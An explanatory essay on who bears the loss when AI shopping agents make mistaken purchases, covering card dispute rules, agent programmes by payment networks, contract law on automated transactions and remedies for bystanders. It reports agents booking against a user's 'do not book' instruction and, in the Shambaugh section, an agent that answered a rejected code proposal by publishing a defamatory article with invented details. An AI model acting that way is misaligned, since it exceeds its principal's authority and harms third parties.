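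The closest match is Visa's condition 13.7, for cancelled merchandise or services, which a Visa bulletin confirms can cover guaranteed reservations. According to *Cancelled Merchandise or Services 13.7*, a page by the dispute software company Quavo, the cardholder must have cancelled and received no credit from the merchant, and the merchant must have failed either to disclose its cancellation policy properly or to apply it. The user should therefore cancel as soon as she learns of the booking. She still has a problem, because the hotel's page said "non-refundable". The agent had access to those words, but she never saw them. She could argue that the hotel disclosed its policy only to a piece of software, but the hotel would reply, with some justification, that it told whoever was making the booking.

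The traveller whose agent booked a hotel in Naples, Florida, has an even weaker case. He authorized a booking, so he can't truthfully call it fraud, and he has no complaint about the hotel. His complaint is that his agent misunderstood him, and the chargeback reason codes cover only the actions of thieves, banks and merchants.

One Mastercard rule could serve as a model. It lets a cardholder dispute digital goods costing $25 or less in total if the seller lacked adequate purchase controls. The seller may have to give a refund even if it delivered exactly what the buyer ordered, because its checkout made unwanted purchases too easy. A similar rule for agents could make refunds depend on the controls around the purchase, although it would make more sense for the agent's provider to pay than the seller.

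### Why the merchant often bears the loss

The hotel receives a name, a card number and an order, but not the user's instruction. Monica Eaton, the founder of Chargebacks911, told TechRound that such disputes depend on what the user told the agent and what the agent inferred, and that most merchants cannot prove either. Her company sells software that keeps these records, but she describes the merchant's position accurately.

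Issuers also have commercial reasons to side with their customers. In the survey behind the Escalent report, 76 percent of issuers reported that cardholders used the card more after winning a dispute that did not involve fraud. Two-thirds of consumers named an easy dispute process among the main things they look for in a new credit card.

Escalent reports that almost 90 percent of card disputes end in the consumer's favour and that 38 percent of consumers disputed at least one transaction in the past year. These are industry figures, and Mastercard sells dispute services. The report also puts disputes at 14 percent of credit card "purchase volume". That is hard to believe, because Americans spend trillions on their cards and the report puts credit and debit card chargebacks at $34 billion for 2025. The 90 percent figure includes disputes over stolen cards and missing parcels, so it is a poor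 guide to how a user would fare after an agent's mistake. It also doesn't mean that merchants paid in 90 percent of cases, since issuers sometimes refund small sums themselves to please a good customer.

Merchants often have little to gain from contesting a chargeback. Those in the survey reported spending $128 on each one, $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal costs. Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) puts the cost to US financial institutions at only $9 to $10 per dispute. It also forecasts 359 million chargebacks worldwide in 2029, 37 percent more than in 2025, which implies about 262 million in 2025. If the $34 billion is also a worldwide figure, the average chargeback was worth about $130, roughly what a merchant spends on handling one.

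A shop that sold an agent a $30 shirt would therefore lose money by contesting the chargeback, even with proof that the user approved the order. A hotel has more reason to contest a chargeback on a $600 room. The survey covered only merchants with revenue of at least $100 million, so a small hotel's costs may be quite different.

Goodwin adds that a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or may lose its payment processor. This gives even an innocent merchant a reason to refund early and keep the dispute off its record.

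Many of these disputes could be settled without a chargeback. Escalent found that cardholders went straight to the issuer in 75 percent of cases. When they asked the merchant first, the merchant answered the question in 44 percent of cases and gave a refund or replacement in another 31 percent. People with simple problems may be more likely to ask the merchant, so these rates would probably fall if everyone asked the merchant first. The hotel user should still call the hotel first, while it can resell the room.

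### False and regretful claims

Merchants and banks call a dispute over a legitimate purchase "friendly fraud," whether the customer has forgotten the purchase or wants to avoid paying. Agents are likely to increase both kinds. Eaton expects customers to find charges on their statements that they no longer recognize, from purchases their agents made three weeks earlier. CardRates notes that buying through a third-party app already causes confusion, because the statement may show an unfamiliar name.

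Regret is harder to deal with, because the customer knows what happened. Goodwin observes that agentic purchases are not designed to encourage deliberation, so second thoughts come after payment. If a regretful user says that the agent ignored her instructions, the hotel cannot check. The Merchant Risk Council, an industry body, warned in an event announcement that the main problem will be honest mistakes, confusion and buyer's remorse rather than traditional fraud. The announcement included little evidence for this, but the mechanism is plausible.

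Software can also file the disputes. PayPal warns that automated systems may submit false claims that items never arrived, and that even a small error rate could produce a large number of them. According to TechRound, the Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents repeating the same mistake, such as ordering duplicates, could overwhelm existing dispute systems.

Some issuers are poorly prepared for this. In Escalent's survey, 20 percent of financial institutions did not track how many transactions each customer disputed. Most of those said this was because they did not want to inconvenience customers.

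### What the networks have published about agents

The payment companies have responded mainly by trying to identify the agent and record the user's instruction. Goodwin reports that Visa requires providers of agentic payments to register with it, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep transaction records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but users can still sue it for exceeding its authority.

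Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* presents the company's certification of agents as a way for merchants to work with agents from any AI platform. Certification helps a hotel distinguish a known shopping agent from an unknown bot, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted the particular room the agent booked.

PayPal's Seller Protection programme, which covers sellers against certain claims, applies its existing test whether a person or an AI placed the order. It considers whether the account holder authorized the payment and whether the item arrived. The seller must have valid proof of shipment or delivery and answer PayPal's questions on time, and PayPal must mark the transaction as eligible. A shop can meet the proof requirement with a tracking number, but a hotel has less evidence to offer when a guest never came. PayPal says it does not assess an AI's intent or behaviour,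 so the programme has no obvious way to handle a complaint that the agent chose badly.

American Express went further in April, when it announced that it would cover mistaken purchases by registered agents. Fortune (2026) noted that few people were using agents to shop at the time. An executive told This Week in Fintech how the scheme is meant to work. A cardholder might ask a registered agent to book a flight once the price drops below a certain amount. The agent sends that instruction to American Express, which stores it and uses it when approving the payment. If the agent then makes an error, the company covers the transaction.

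The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are narrower than the announcement suggests:

- The promise applies only to US credit cards that American Express itself issues, and only to registered agents that use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express an instruction that the cardholder authenticated, and the purchase must deviate from it.
- The cardholder must first try to return the purchase to the merchant, where that is possible.
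- American Express may refuse a claim if the instruction was subjective or impossible to verify. Its examples are "best" and "really nice".

If the company accepts a claim, it covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

If the traveller's authenticated instruction was "a hotel in Naples, Italy, for under $700" and the agent booked one in Naples, Florida, he would have a good claim. If the instruction said only "a quiet hotel in Naples", the Florida booking arguably matches it, and American Express may refuse to judge words like "quiet".

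The promise applies only when the cardholder authorized the agent to make a purchase, so it would not cover the user who told her agent not to book at all. She would have to use the ordinary dispute process, even though her agent's error was more blatant. American Express plans to let agents pay only after the cardholder has approved a purchase, which should prevent such a booking.

American Express says it will offer the protection "in the future", and its page lists agent registration as under development. The terms also do not specify whether the company would absorb the loss or recover it from the merchant or the provider.

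### Who should bear the loss?

Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan Chase, told Payments Dive that it was unclear who must fix an agent's mistaken purchase and that "the rules here are not fully formed yet". The loss could fall on the user, the merchant, the bank or the provider. A sensible rule would put it on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply, unless that party cannot insure against the loss or the rule would attract too many false claims.

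**The user** already bears the loss under Wells Fargo's terms. She chose the agent, and she can prevent some errors with little effort by writing "Naples, Italy" or setting a spending limit. If she cannot get a refund, she also has no reason to make a false claim. But she cannot inspect or repair the software, and a $600 loss hurts her far more than it hurts a company that can spread such losses over thousands of purchases. A provider that never pays for errors also has less reason to fix them. Making the user pay is reasonable when her instructions were vague, but harsh when they were clear.

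In June, Kaitlin Asrow, acting head of New York's Department of Financial Services, said the regulator wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). This suggests the regulator is unlikely to favor leaving every loss with the user, but it does not settle which company should pay instead.

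One option is to make the merchant pay. A hotel can display its cancellation terms where an agent will find them and allow free cancellation for an hour after booking, but it cannot stop an agent from disobeying an instruction the hotel never sees. Merchants can raise prices to spread the losses, but then customers without agents help cover losses caused by other people's software. Goodwin points out that large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, while smaller ones are less likely to have that bargaining power. Making merchants pay also invites the most false claims, because they have the least access to the instruction. The merchant should pay when it hid its terms or delivered the wrong thing, as it would with a human buyer.

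The bank could bear the loss. In the UK, the sending and receiving payment firms split a scam victim's loss equally, up to £85,000, and the law firm Freshfields (2026) considers what would happen if the UK extended this approach to agents' payments. Banks can spread losses over millions of customers and block unusual payments, but a $600 hotel charge looks normal to them. A bank that refunded everyone who blamed an agent would attract false claims and give users little reason to write careful instructions. Freshfields thinks payment firms' total losses could be significant because agents can make payments so fast, and suggests they consider contracts that share the risk with agent developers.

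In September, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards, expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The warning accompanied a set of principles, according to *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026). The risks are real, but banks also have an interest in attributing them to other companies' products.

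**The provider.** At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. This is the most convincing position when the instruction was clear. The provider can check the order against the instruction before paying, and a single fix protects all its users. It can also cover mistakes by setting aside a little of its income from each purchase or buying insurance, although a new company short of money may fail before it pays anyone.

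False claims are less of a problem for the provider than for the merchant, because the provider has the user's instruction. But the provider also has a stake in what its records show, so someone else should hold a copy, as American Express plans to do.

Disputes are harder to settle when the instructions don't cover the problem. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight meeting every preference the user stated, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. She should win that argument, because the provider can foresee the problem and add a check on connection times once for all users. She should lose if she just dislikes the airline and never said so.

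Users would find it hard to collect from providers directly, so the issuing bank could refund the user first and then recover the money from the provider. The current chargeback system does not allow this, because it moves money only between the issuer and the acquirer. But Visa already requires providers to register, and it could make them agree to cover these refunds as a condition of registration. The user who said "do not book" would then get her $600 from the issuer, the issuer would collect it from the provider, and the hotel would keep its payment.

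## When can a contract made by an agent be undone?

A successful chargeback does not cancel the hotel booking. If the booking is a valid contract, the hotel can still bill the user for $600 and sue her if she doesn't pay. To avoid the debt, she has to show either that the agent's booking never bound her or that the law releases her because of a mistake. The same rules apply when a hotel wants to get out of a bad bargain that its own software made.

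### Whose act is an automated booking?

The user never saw the hotel's terms, and nobody at the hotel read her order, but she and the hotel can still have a contract. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The user's agent and the hotel's booking system are both electronic agents because they are programs that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one.

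Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal. Under the Act's official comments, that intention comes from programming and using the machine. A company that sets its stock system to reorder paper when supplies run low intends to buy the paper, even though nobody decides on any particular order. Section 9 attributes such an order to the company because, under the comments, the software is the company's tool, and people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use.

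Treating the agent as a tool gives the user fewer ways to undo the contract. If a human assistant had booked the room against her orders, she could argue that he had neither actual nor apparent authority. She can't argue that about a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed. Like someone who pressed the "book" button by accident, she has to rely on the law of mistake.

But she could argue that the comments' examples differ from her case. In them, an employee signs an order "pursuant to authority" and a computer orders goods "within particular parameters", and neither does something the employer or user had forbidden. Under Section 9, the legal effect of an order also depends on the circumstances and other law, so a court could still apply the rules on authority. The drafters foresaw software that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition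 of an electronic agent.

The UN's trade law commission has a similar starting point in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 as a template for national laws. According to the commission's guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution. However, the article does not displace the law of agency or settle the legal consequences of attribution.

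In August, a US appeals court also treated an agent's act as the user's, but under a different law. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in users' Amazon accounts, under the federal law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit held that Perplexity does not "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant, and took the view that the users do, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reached this view even though the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A provider could cite the case to argue that a booking is the user's act too. But the court was interpreting "access" in a hacking statute,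 at an early stage of the case, and did not decide who is bound by a purchase.

### Whose mistake does the law excuse?

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a generous rule on mistakes, but it protects people dealing with someone else's software. Suppose a traveller wants one room, types "11" on a hotel's automated website, and the site takes the order without letting her check or correct it. She can undo the booking if she promptly tells the hotel about the error and says she did not intend to be bound. She must also follow the hotel's reasonable instructions for returning anything she received, and must not have benefited from it. If the site showed her a confirmation screen with the number of rooms, she can't use this rule.

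If the traveller's own agent enters "11", the rule doesn't help her, because it covers only errors "made by the individual". The comments call a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and leave it to other rules. The rule also doesn't help if she made the error herself while instructing her agent, for instance by writing "Naples" without naming the country, because she was then dealing with her own agent and not the hotel's. Arguing that the agent really belongs to its provider would not help her either, because section 10 concerns errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and the provider is not a party to the hotel booking.

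As a result, a person who books by hand has more protection than one who has an agent do it. The drafters wanted to encourage businesses that use automated systems to add confirmation steps for their human customers. But a hotel's confirmation page does little to protect a customer whose agent clicks through it. The Act gives the agent's provider no similar incentive.

Another part of section 10 could help the user, but only if the hotel and its customers agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. For example, a booking platform's rules might require agents to attach the user's signed instruction and hotels to compare it with the order. If the agent attaches "search only" and the hotel skips the comparison, the user can undo the booking, because the hotel would have caught the error by following the procedure.

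The remaining option is the ordinary law of mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US law, a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption can sometimes avoid the contract. The mistake must have a material effect, and the party must not bear the risk of it. It must also be true either that enforcement would be unconscionable or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it.

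The hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake, because it received an order for one room at its asking price of $600. If the agent had booked 60 rooms for one guest on one night, the hotel should have noticed. The hotel can also argue that anyone who lets software shop for them takes the risk that it will misbehave. The hotel can't use its terms to exclude the law of mistake altogether, because section 10 forbids that, but it has little need to for an ordinary booking at an ordinary price.

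### A trade at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes in automated contracts is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades on a cryptocurrency exchange. No one was monitoring the trades, which were made at a price so strange that any observer would have suspected an error.

Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. Its software set these offers using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software to match. The software lost access to outside prices and stopped making offers for trades between ether and bitcoin. Someone had also disabled the setting that would have triggered a warning.

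Over six days, traders used up most of the offers that remained. B2C2, another market maker, ran a program that normally calculated its prices from other people's offers. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had written in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the program would keep running if there were too few offers. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

Because of the shortage of offers, Quoine's system also wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether to trade as borrowers who might be unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades on 19 April, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

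At 6:15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments, although under its own terms a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine had warned in a risk statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but B2C2 sued and the courts held that this statement was not part of the contract.

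Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what the other party knew or ought to have known, but neither side knew about these trades until after they were made.

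Four of the five judges considered the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he wrote the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken person would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also counted anything that he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. Otherwise, a programmer could discover an error, leave the program running and profit from the error.

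Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback mainly to keep the program working and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He had lowered the figure twice and did not know about the password problem. His email showed only what he realized afterwards. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which is a mistake about the circumstances, not about a term of the trades.

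The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the trades should be voidable. He would have asked what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances of the trades at the time, and the morning email showed the answer. In his view, a court should not enforce a contract when both sides recognize a fundamental error as soon as they see it, the error is easy to correct, and no one else's rights are affected.

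The majority dismissed Quoine's appeal on breach of contract but overturned a finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had since risen so much, and had left damages for a later hearing.

The court's decision is easier to defend than the test the majority used. Quoine caused the breakdown and had told its customers that trades were final, so it was reasonable for Quoine to bear the loss. Reversing the trades was also more complicated than it looked, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. But the majority's test would also protect a party who receives an absurd windfall from an innocent person, as long as no programmer planned for it.

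### When the programmer set no price rule

The majority designed its test for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may book a room on Monday and decline the same room on Tuesday. Boonen chose the number 10, so a court could ask him why, but the developers of such an agent probably never chose a price.

Suppose a hotel's software lists a $600 suite for $6 by mistake, and a traveller's AI agent books it for ten nights. To cancel the booking, the hotel must show that someone on the traveller's side knew, or should have known, about the error. If only the knowledge of the model's developers counts, the hotel will almost always lose, because they had never heard of the hotel.

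The traveller is a better candidate, because the majority also considered the person running the program. If he told the agent to find pricing errors and book before anyone noticed, he is in the position the majority feared Boonen might be in. If he only asked for a cheap suite, he knew nothing about the error, though the agent may have written in its working notes that the price looked like a mistake. It is unclear under the Singapore test whether those notes count as anyone's knowledge.

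The majority quoted two academics, Low and Mik, who warned that people who trade by algorithm could become immune to claims of mistake because they never know about a contract when it is made. Considering what the programmer knew resolves this problem for software like B2C2's. The problem remains for a language model, because there may be no programmer with relevant knowledge.

Mance's approach suits these agents better. A court can ask what an honest traveller would have thought on first seeing a $6 suite, and it does not need to find out who chose the price. But neither side can rely on a deal until someone has looked at it. The Singapore court can still develop a different test for AI. The trial judge expected the law to change, particularly for a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

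Neither approach would release the user from her $600 room booking, because an honest hotel manager who read the booking in the morning would see nothing wrong with it.

### How stock exchanges cancel mistaken trades

US stock markets can cancel trades made at absurd prices without investigating what anyone knew. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule of FINRA, which oversees US brokers, the main test is how far the price was from the last reported sale. For a stock worth more than $50, a gap of 3 percent is enough during normal hours, and 6 percent outside them. Cheaper stocks require a wider gap. When an event affects several securities within five minutes, the required gap is 10 percent for between five and 19 securities, and generally 30 percent for 20 or more.

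Members of the Nasdaq exchange, such as brokerage firms, have 30 minutes after a trade to request a review of it, according to a Federal Register (2009) notice of changes at the exchange. So an ordinary investor needs a broker who acts quickly. The request must identify the trade and explain why it is clearly erroneous. If the price gap is large enough, Nasdaq notifies the other side as soon as practicable, generally within 30 minutes.

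The price test does not depend on what the other side has done since the trade. A trader who bought shares in a cancelled trade and has already resold them may have to buy replacements at a higher price, even if she did nothing wrong. Her main protection is the short deadline, because she should learn within about an hour that the trade is in doubt. If she appeals, the trade stays on the public record until the appeal is over. Some decisions cannot be appealed, including those that FINRA makes jointly with other market regulators.

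Quoine's trades would have met any of these price tests by a wide margin. But a member who discovered them the next morning would have missed the 30-minute deadline, so a similar rule would have helped only if someone had been watching overnight or the exchange could act on its own.

Exchanges have since come to rely more on prevention. In a 2022 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Nasdaq proposed limiting reviews during regular hours because price bands already offered similar protection against erroneous trades.

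This system would be hard to copy for hotel rooms, because a share has a last sale price that everyone can see, while the price of a room varies with the date, the view and the cancellation terms. A booking site could still cancel orders at a hundredth of the hotel's usual rate, or for many times the usual number of rooms. That would deal with the $6 suite and the 60 rooms, but it would not help a user whose agent bought the wrong thing at a normal price, which is probably the more common complaint.

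### Rules for unexpected actions

Article 8, an optional rule in UNCITRAL's Model Law, stops the other party to a contract from relying on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule covers AI systems that work as designed but do something surprising, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders.

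The first condition may become harder to satisfy as people learn more about agents. A user who tells an agent not to book can reasonably expect that it won't. But if the provider warns her that the agent sometimes ignores instructions, the hotel can argue that she should have expected it to ignore hers. UNCITRAL accepts that information about a system's design may be relevant, but adds that users may not readily understand it. A court should give little weight to a general warning buried in the terms of use, because otherwise providers could remove their customers' protection by admitting that the product is unreliable.

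The user fails the second condition in any case, because the hotel could not see her instruction. That would change if the agent had sent the hotel a note reading "search only, do not book" with the order. The hotel that listed a suite for $6 would meet the condition, because a traveller should know that no hotel expects to sell one at that price. Quoine's customers might also have won under this article if a court had looked at what a reasonable trader in B2C2's position should have known. But the parties can agree to exclude the article, and B2C2 would have argued that the word "irreversible" in Quoine's terms did so.

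The Model Law covers only the two parties to the contract and leaves any claim the user has against the agent's provider to national law. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules that cover more of the dispute. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* apply to the contracts that consumers make through digital assistants, set requirements for the assistants' design, and address the supplier's liability to third parties.

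That wider scope matters when an agent does something unexpected. Under article 8, the loss can only fall on one of two parties, who may both be innocent, while rules that include the supplier can place it on the company that built the agent. But the institute's rules are a proposal, and a user cannot rely on them in court unless a legislature adopts them.

Businesses can write their own rules in the meantime. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. For example, a hotel chain and a corporate travel agency could agree that an AI agent's order for more than ten rooms does not bind anyone until a person at the agency confirms it. But a traveller booking one room usually has to accept the hotel's terms.

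## What can people do who never dealt with the agent?

The traveller found the hotel full because someone else's agent had booked the last room. He has no contract to cancel and no payment to dispute, since the extra $250 he spent went to a hotel across town that did nothing wrong. Shi and DiFranzo point out that whoever runs an agent can hold a complete technical record while the person affected has no notice, no number identifying the action and no way to ask for a correction. They suggest that this person may need only a few facts: what the agent did to them, what authority it claimed, which organization is responsible and where to seek a correction.

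Even with all those facts, the traveller would probably get nothing, since losing the last room to a quicker buyer is not a legal wrong. If he had already reserved the room, he would have a good claim, but against the hotel. A bystander has a serious grievance against an agent's user or provider when the agent did something to him that would be wrong if a human did it, such as deleting his files or publishing falsehoods about him.

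### The Shambaugh case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python that people download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. The project received so many AI-written proposals that it required a human who understood the code to be involved in each one. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and Shambaugh closed it. According to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to an article it had written about him.

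The article was titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that it accused him of prejudice, attributed his decision to insecurity, presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the internet.

Shambaugh had nobody to complain to, so he wrote a blog post asking whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The agent apologized in the GitHub discussion and in a new post. But the article stayed online, and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects.

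The agent's operator, the user who had set it up, came forward anonymously after six days. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, the operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator had told it to answer comments without asking first, but denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported complaints, the operator only told it to "act more professional". Outsiders cannot verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the article without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI.

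Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. The agent and its operator both apologized, though Shambaugh considered the operator's apology half-hearted. His posts don't mention a retraction of the article.

By then the agent had persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took its side, usually where people had followed a link directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up. He asked for a correction, and the site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication. This is the only formal correction his posts record, and it came from an identifiable publisher with an editor and a reputation to protect.

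### Finding the operator

A lawsuit needs a defendant, and someone willing to go to court has a better chance of finding one than Shambaugh suggested. In his first post, republished by the AI Incident Database (2026), he wrote that it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent is running on. GitHub lets software use an account, but its terms require a human to set the account up, provide a valid email address (though not a real name) and take responsibility for what the software does.

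A bystander who wants that email address needs a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. According to GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, the company can respond to a valid subpoena with names, email addresses, billing information and some of the internet addresses used to reach the account. GitHub asks for at least two weeks to process a request and normally warns the account's owner, who can challenge it.

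In the US, the bystander would typically sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask for the subpoena. Courts protect anonymous speech, so curiosity alone is not a sufficient reason. In California, a libel claimant must first produce enough evidence to support the claim, under a 2008 appeal decision, *Krinsky v. Doe 6*. If GitHub has only an IP address, he needs a second subpoena for the internet provider. He may not be able to identify an operator who used a throwaway email account and a service that hides the user's location.

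This procedure only produces a name. It doesn't take the article down or compensate anyone, and the legal fees would far exceed the traveller's $250. Some agents also act where there is no platform like GitHub to ask. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call such settings "open environments", meaning public infrastructure on which agents operate with no central governing authority.

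### Complaining to the platform

The website where the action appeared can often reverse it without knowing who ran the agent. A customer of the Australian gym lost his place on its waiting list because of someone else's booking assistant. The gym could likewise restore his place without knowing who ran the assistant or deciding who was at fault.

To get a published article removed, the complainant has to persuade the platform that the text breaks the law or the platform's rules. GitHub's terms allow it to remove such content but do not require it to. In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields websites from liability for what others post. This protection can apply even after a claimant has won against the author. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment against an online reviewer, but the California Supreme Court held that she could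 not use it to make the review site Yelp remove the reviews.

European rules put more pressure on the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and a host that knows about such content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives websites a defence for material that users post, but a site can lose it if the claimant cannot identify the author and the site mishandles a proper notice of complaint. This rule is useful against anonymous agents, because a site that cannot get an answer from the author has to remove the post to keep its defence.

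Removing the article takes it off the platform, but doesn't remove copies on other sites or change the minds of people who have read it. The platform pays no compensation for the time the article was online.

### Correcting or erasing personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require whoever controls the use of their personal data (the controller) to correct inaccurate data and, in some circumstances, to erase data. They do not have to prove carelessness or loss. The controller normally has a month to respond. When an agent has written an article about someone, the controller is most likely the agent's operator, though a provider that helps decide what data the agent uses, and why, may also be a controller.

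The regulation exempts purely personal activities, but an operator probably could not rely on that exemption for a public blog, because in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice refused a similar one to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish woman who had put information about fellow church volunteers on a web page.

The right to correction works best for facts. An operator could correct a wrong date or an invented event, but the claim that Shambaugh acted out of insecurity is hard to call inaccurate data. The right to erasure does not apply where publication is necessary for freedom of expression, and neither right can be enforced against an unidentified operator. A European can still ask a search engine to stop showing the article in results for their name. That would partly address Shambaugh's worry about a future employer looking him up, although the article itself would remain online. The US has no general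 federal law that gives people these rights.

A bystander should save a copy of the article before asking anyone to erase anything, because the article is also his evidence. Shambaugh had good reason to want the account preserved.

### Defamation

A defamation claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about him to someone else and that it harmed his reputation. In the US he must also show fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

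Shambaugh and the news site The Decoder call the article defamatory, but a US court might find that much of it isn't. The accusations of "prejudice" and "insecurity" are mostly opinions about his reasons for a real decision. The invented details would be a better basis for a claim, if they were damaging enough.

Fault is hard to prove when no human read the text before it was published. If the operator's account is true, the operator could not have known that anything in the article was false. Shambaugh could still argue that the operator was negligent in letting an agent publish without review, with the instruction "Don't stand down" in its configuration file. Actual malice would be much harder to show, at least before the complaints arrived. After that, the operator had reason to check the article, and leaving it online became harder to excuse.

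Claims against AI companies face the same problem. The activist Robby Starbuck has sued Google over allegedly defamatory statements by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory for proving actual malice "sensational", and its subtitle refers to a chatbot that allegedly "rats out its maker". Statements from a chatbot accused of inventing facts about Starbuck would be weak evidence of what Google knew. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) reports on another case over AI-generated content, involving a University of Tennessee coach.

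In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a libel case brought by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information about him, but the journalist had not believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about such errors. A person attacked in an article that an agent publishes has a better case than Walters had, because the public sees no such warning and, as Shambaugh found, some readers believe such articles.

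In a successful defamation case, the court awards damages and may order the author to delete the statements it found defamatory, which undoes some of the harm. But a US claimant who has only a judgment against an operator who has vanished may get neither the money nor the deletion.

### Negligence and California's AB 316

A bystander can sue the user for giving an agent too much freedom, or the provider for releasing it without sensible safeguards. Either way, he must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. If he wins, he receives money, but the agent's action stands unless someone reverses it separately. California law generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 316.

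AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers private users as well as companies. If California law applied to the Shambaugh case, the operator could not rely on the claim that the agent had decided on the article by itself.

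The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence and creates no new liability, so the claimant still has to prove carelessness. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Late amendments clarified the bill's effect on other defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025).

The argument that AB 316 forbids is close to the ones it permits. An operator may not argue "the agent did it, not me", but may argue "nobody could have foreseen that a coding agent would attack a maintainer's character". The configuration file would weaken the second argument, because it contained instructions to have strong opinions and to "call things out". A provider sued over the same article could cite the file as evidence that the operator was to blame. AB 316 will matter most where a defendant has no better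 argument than the agent's independence.

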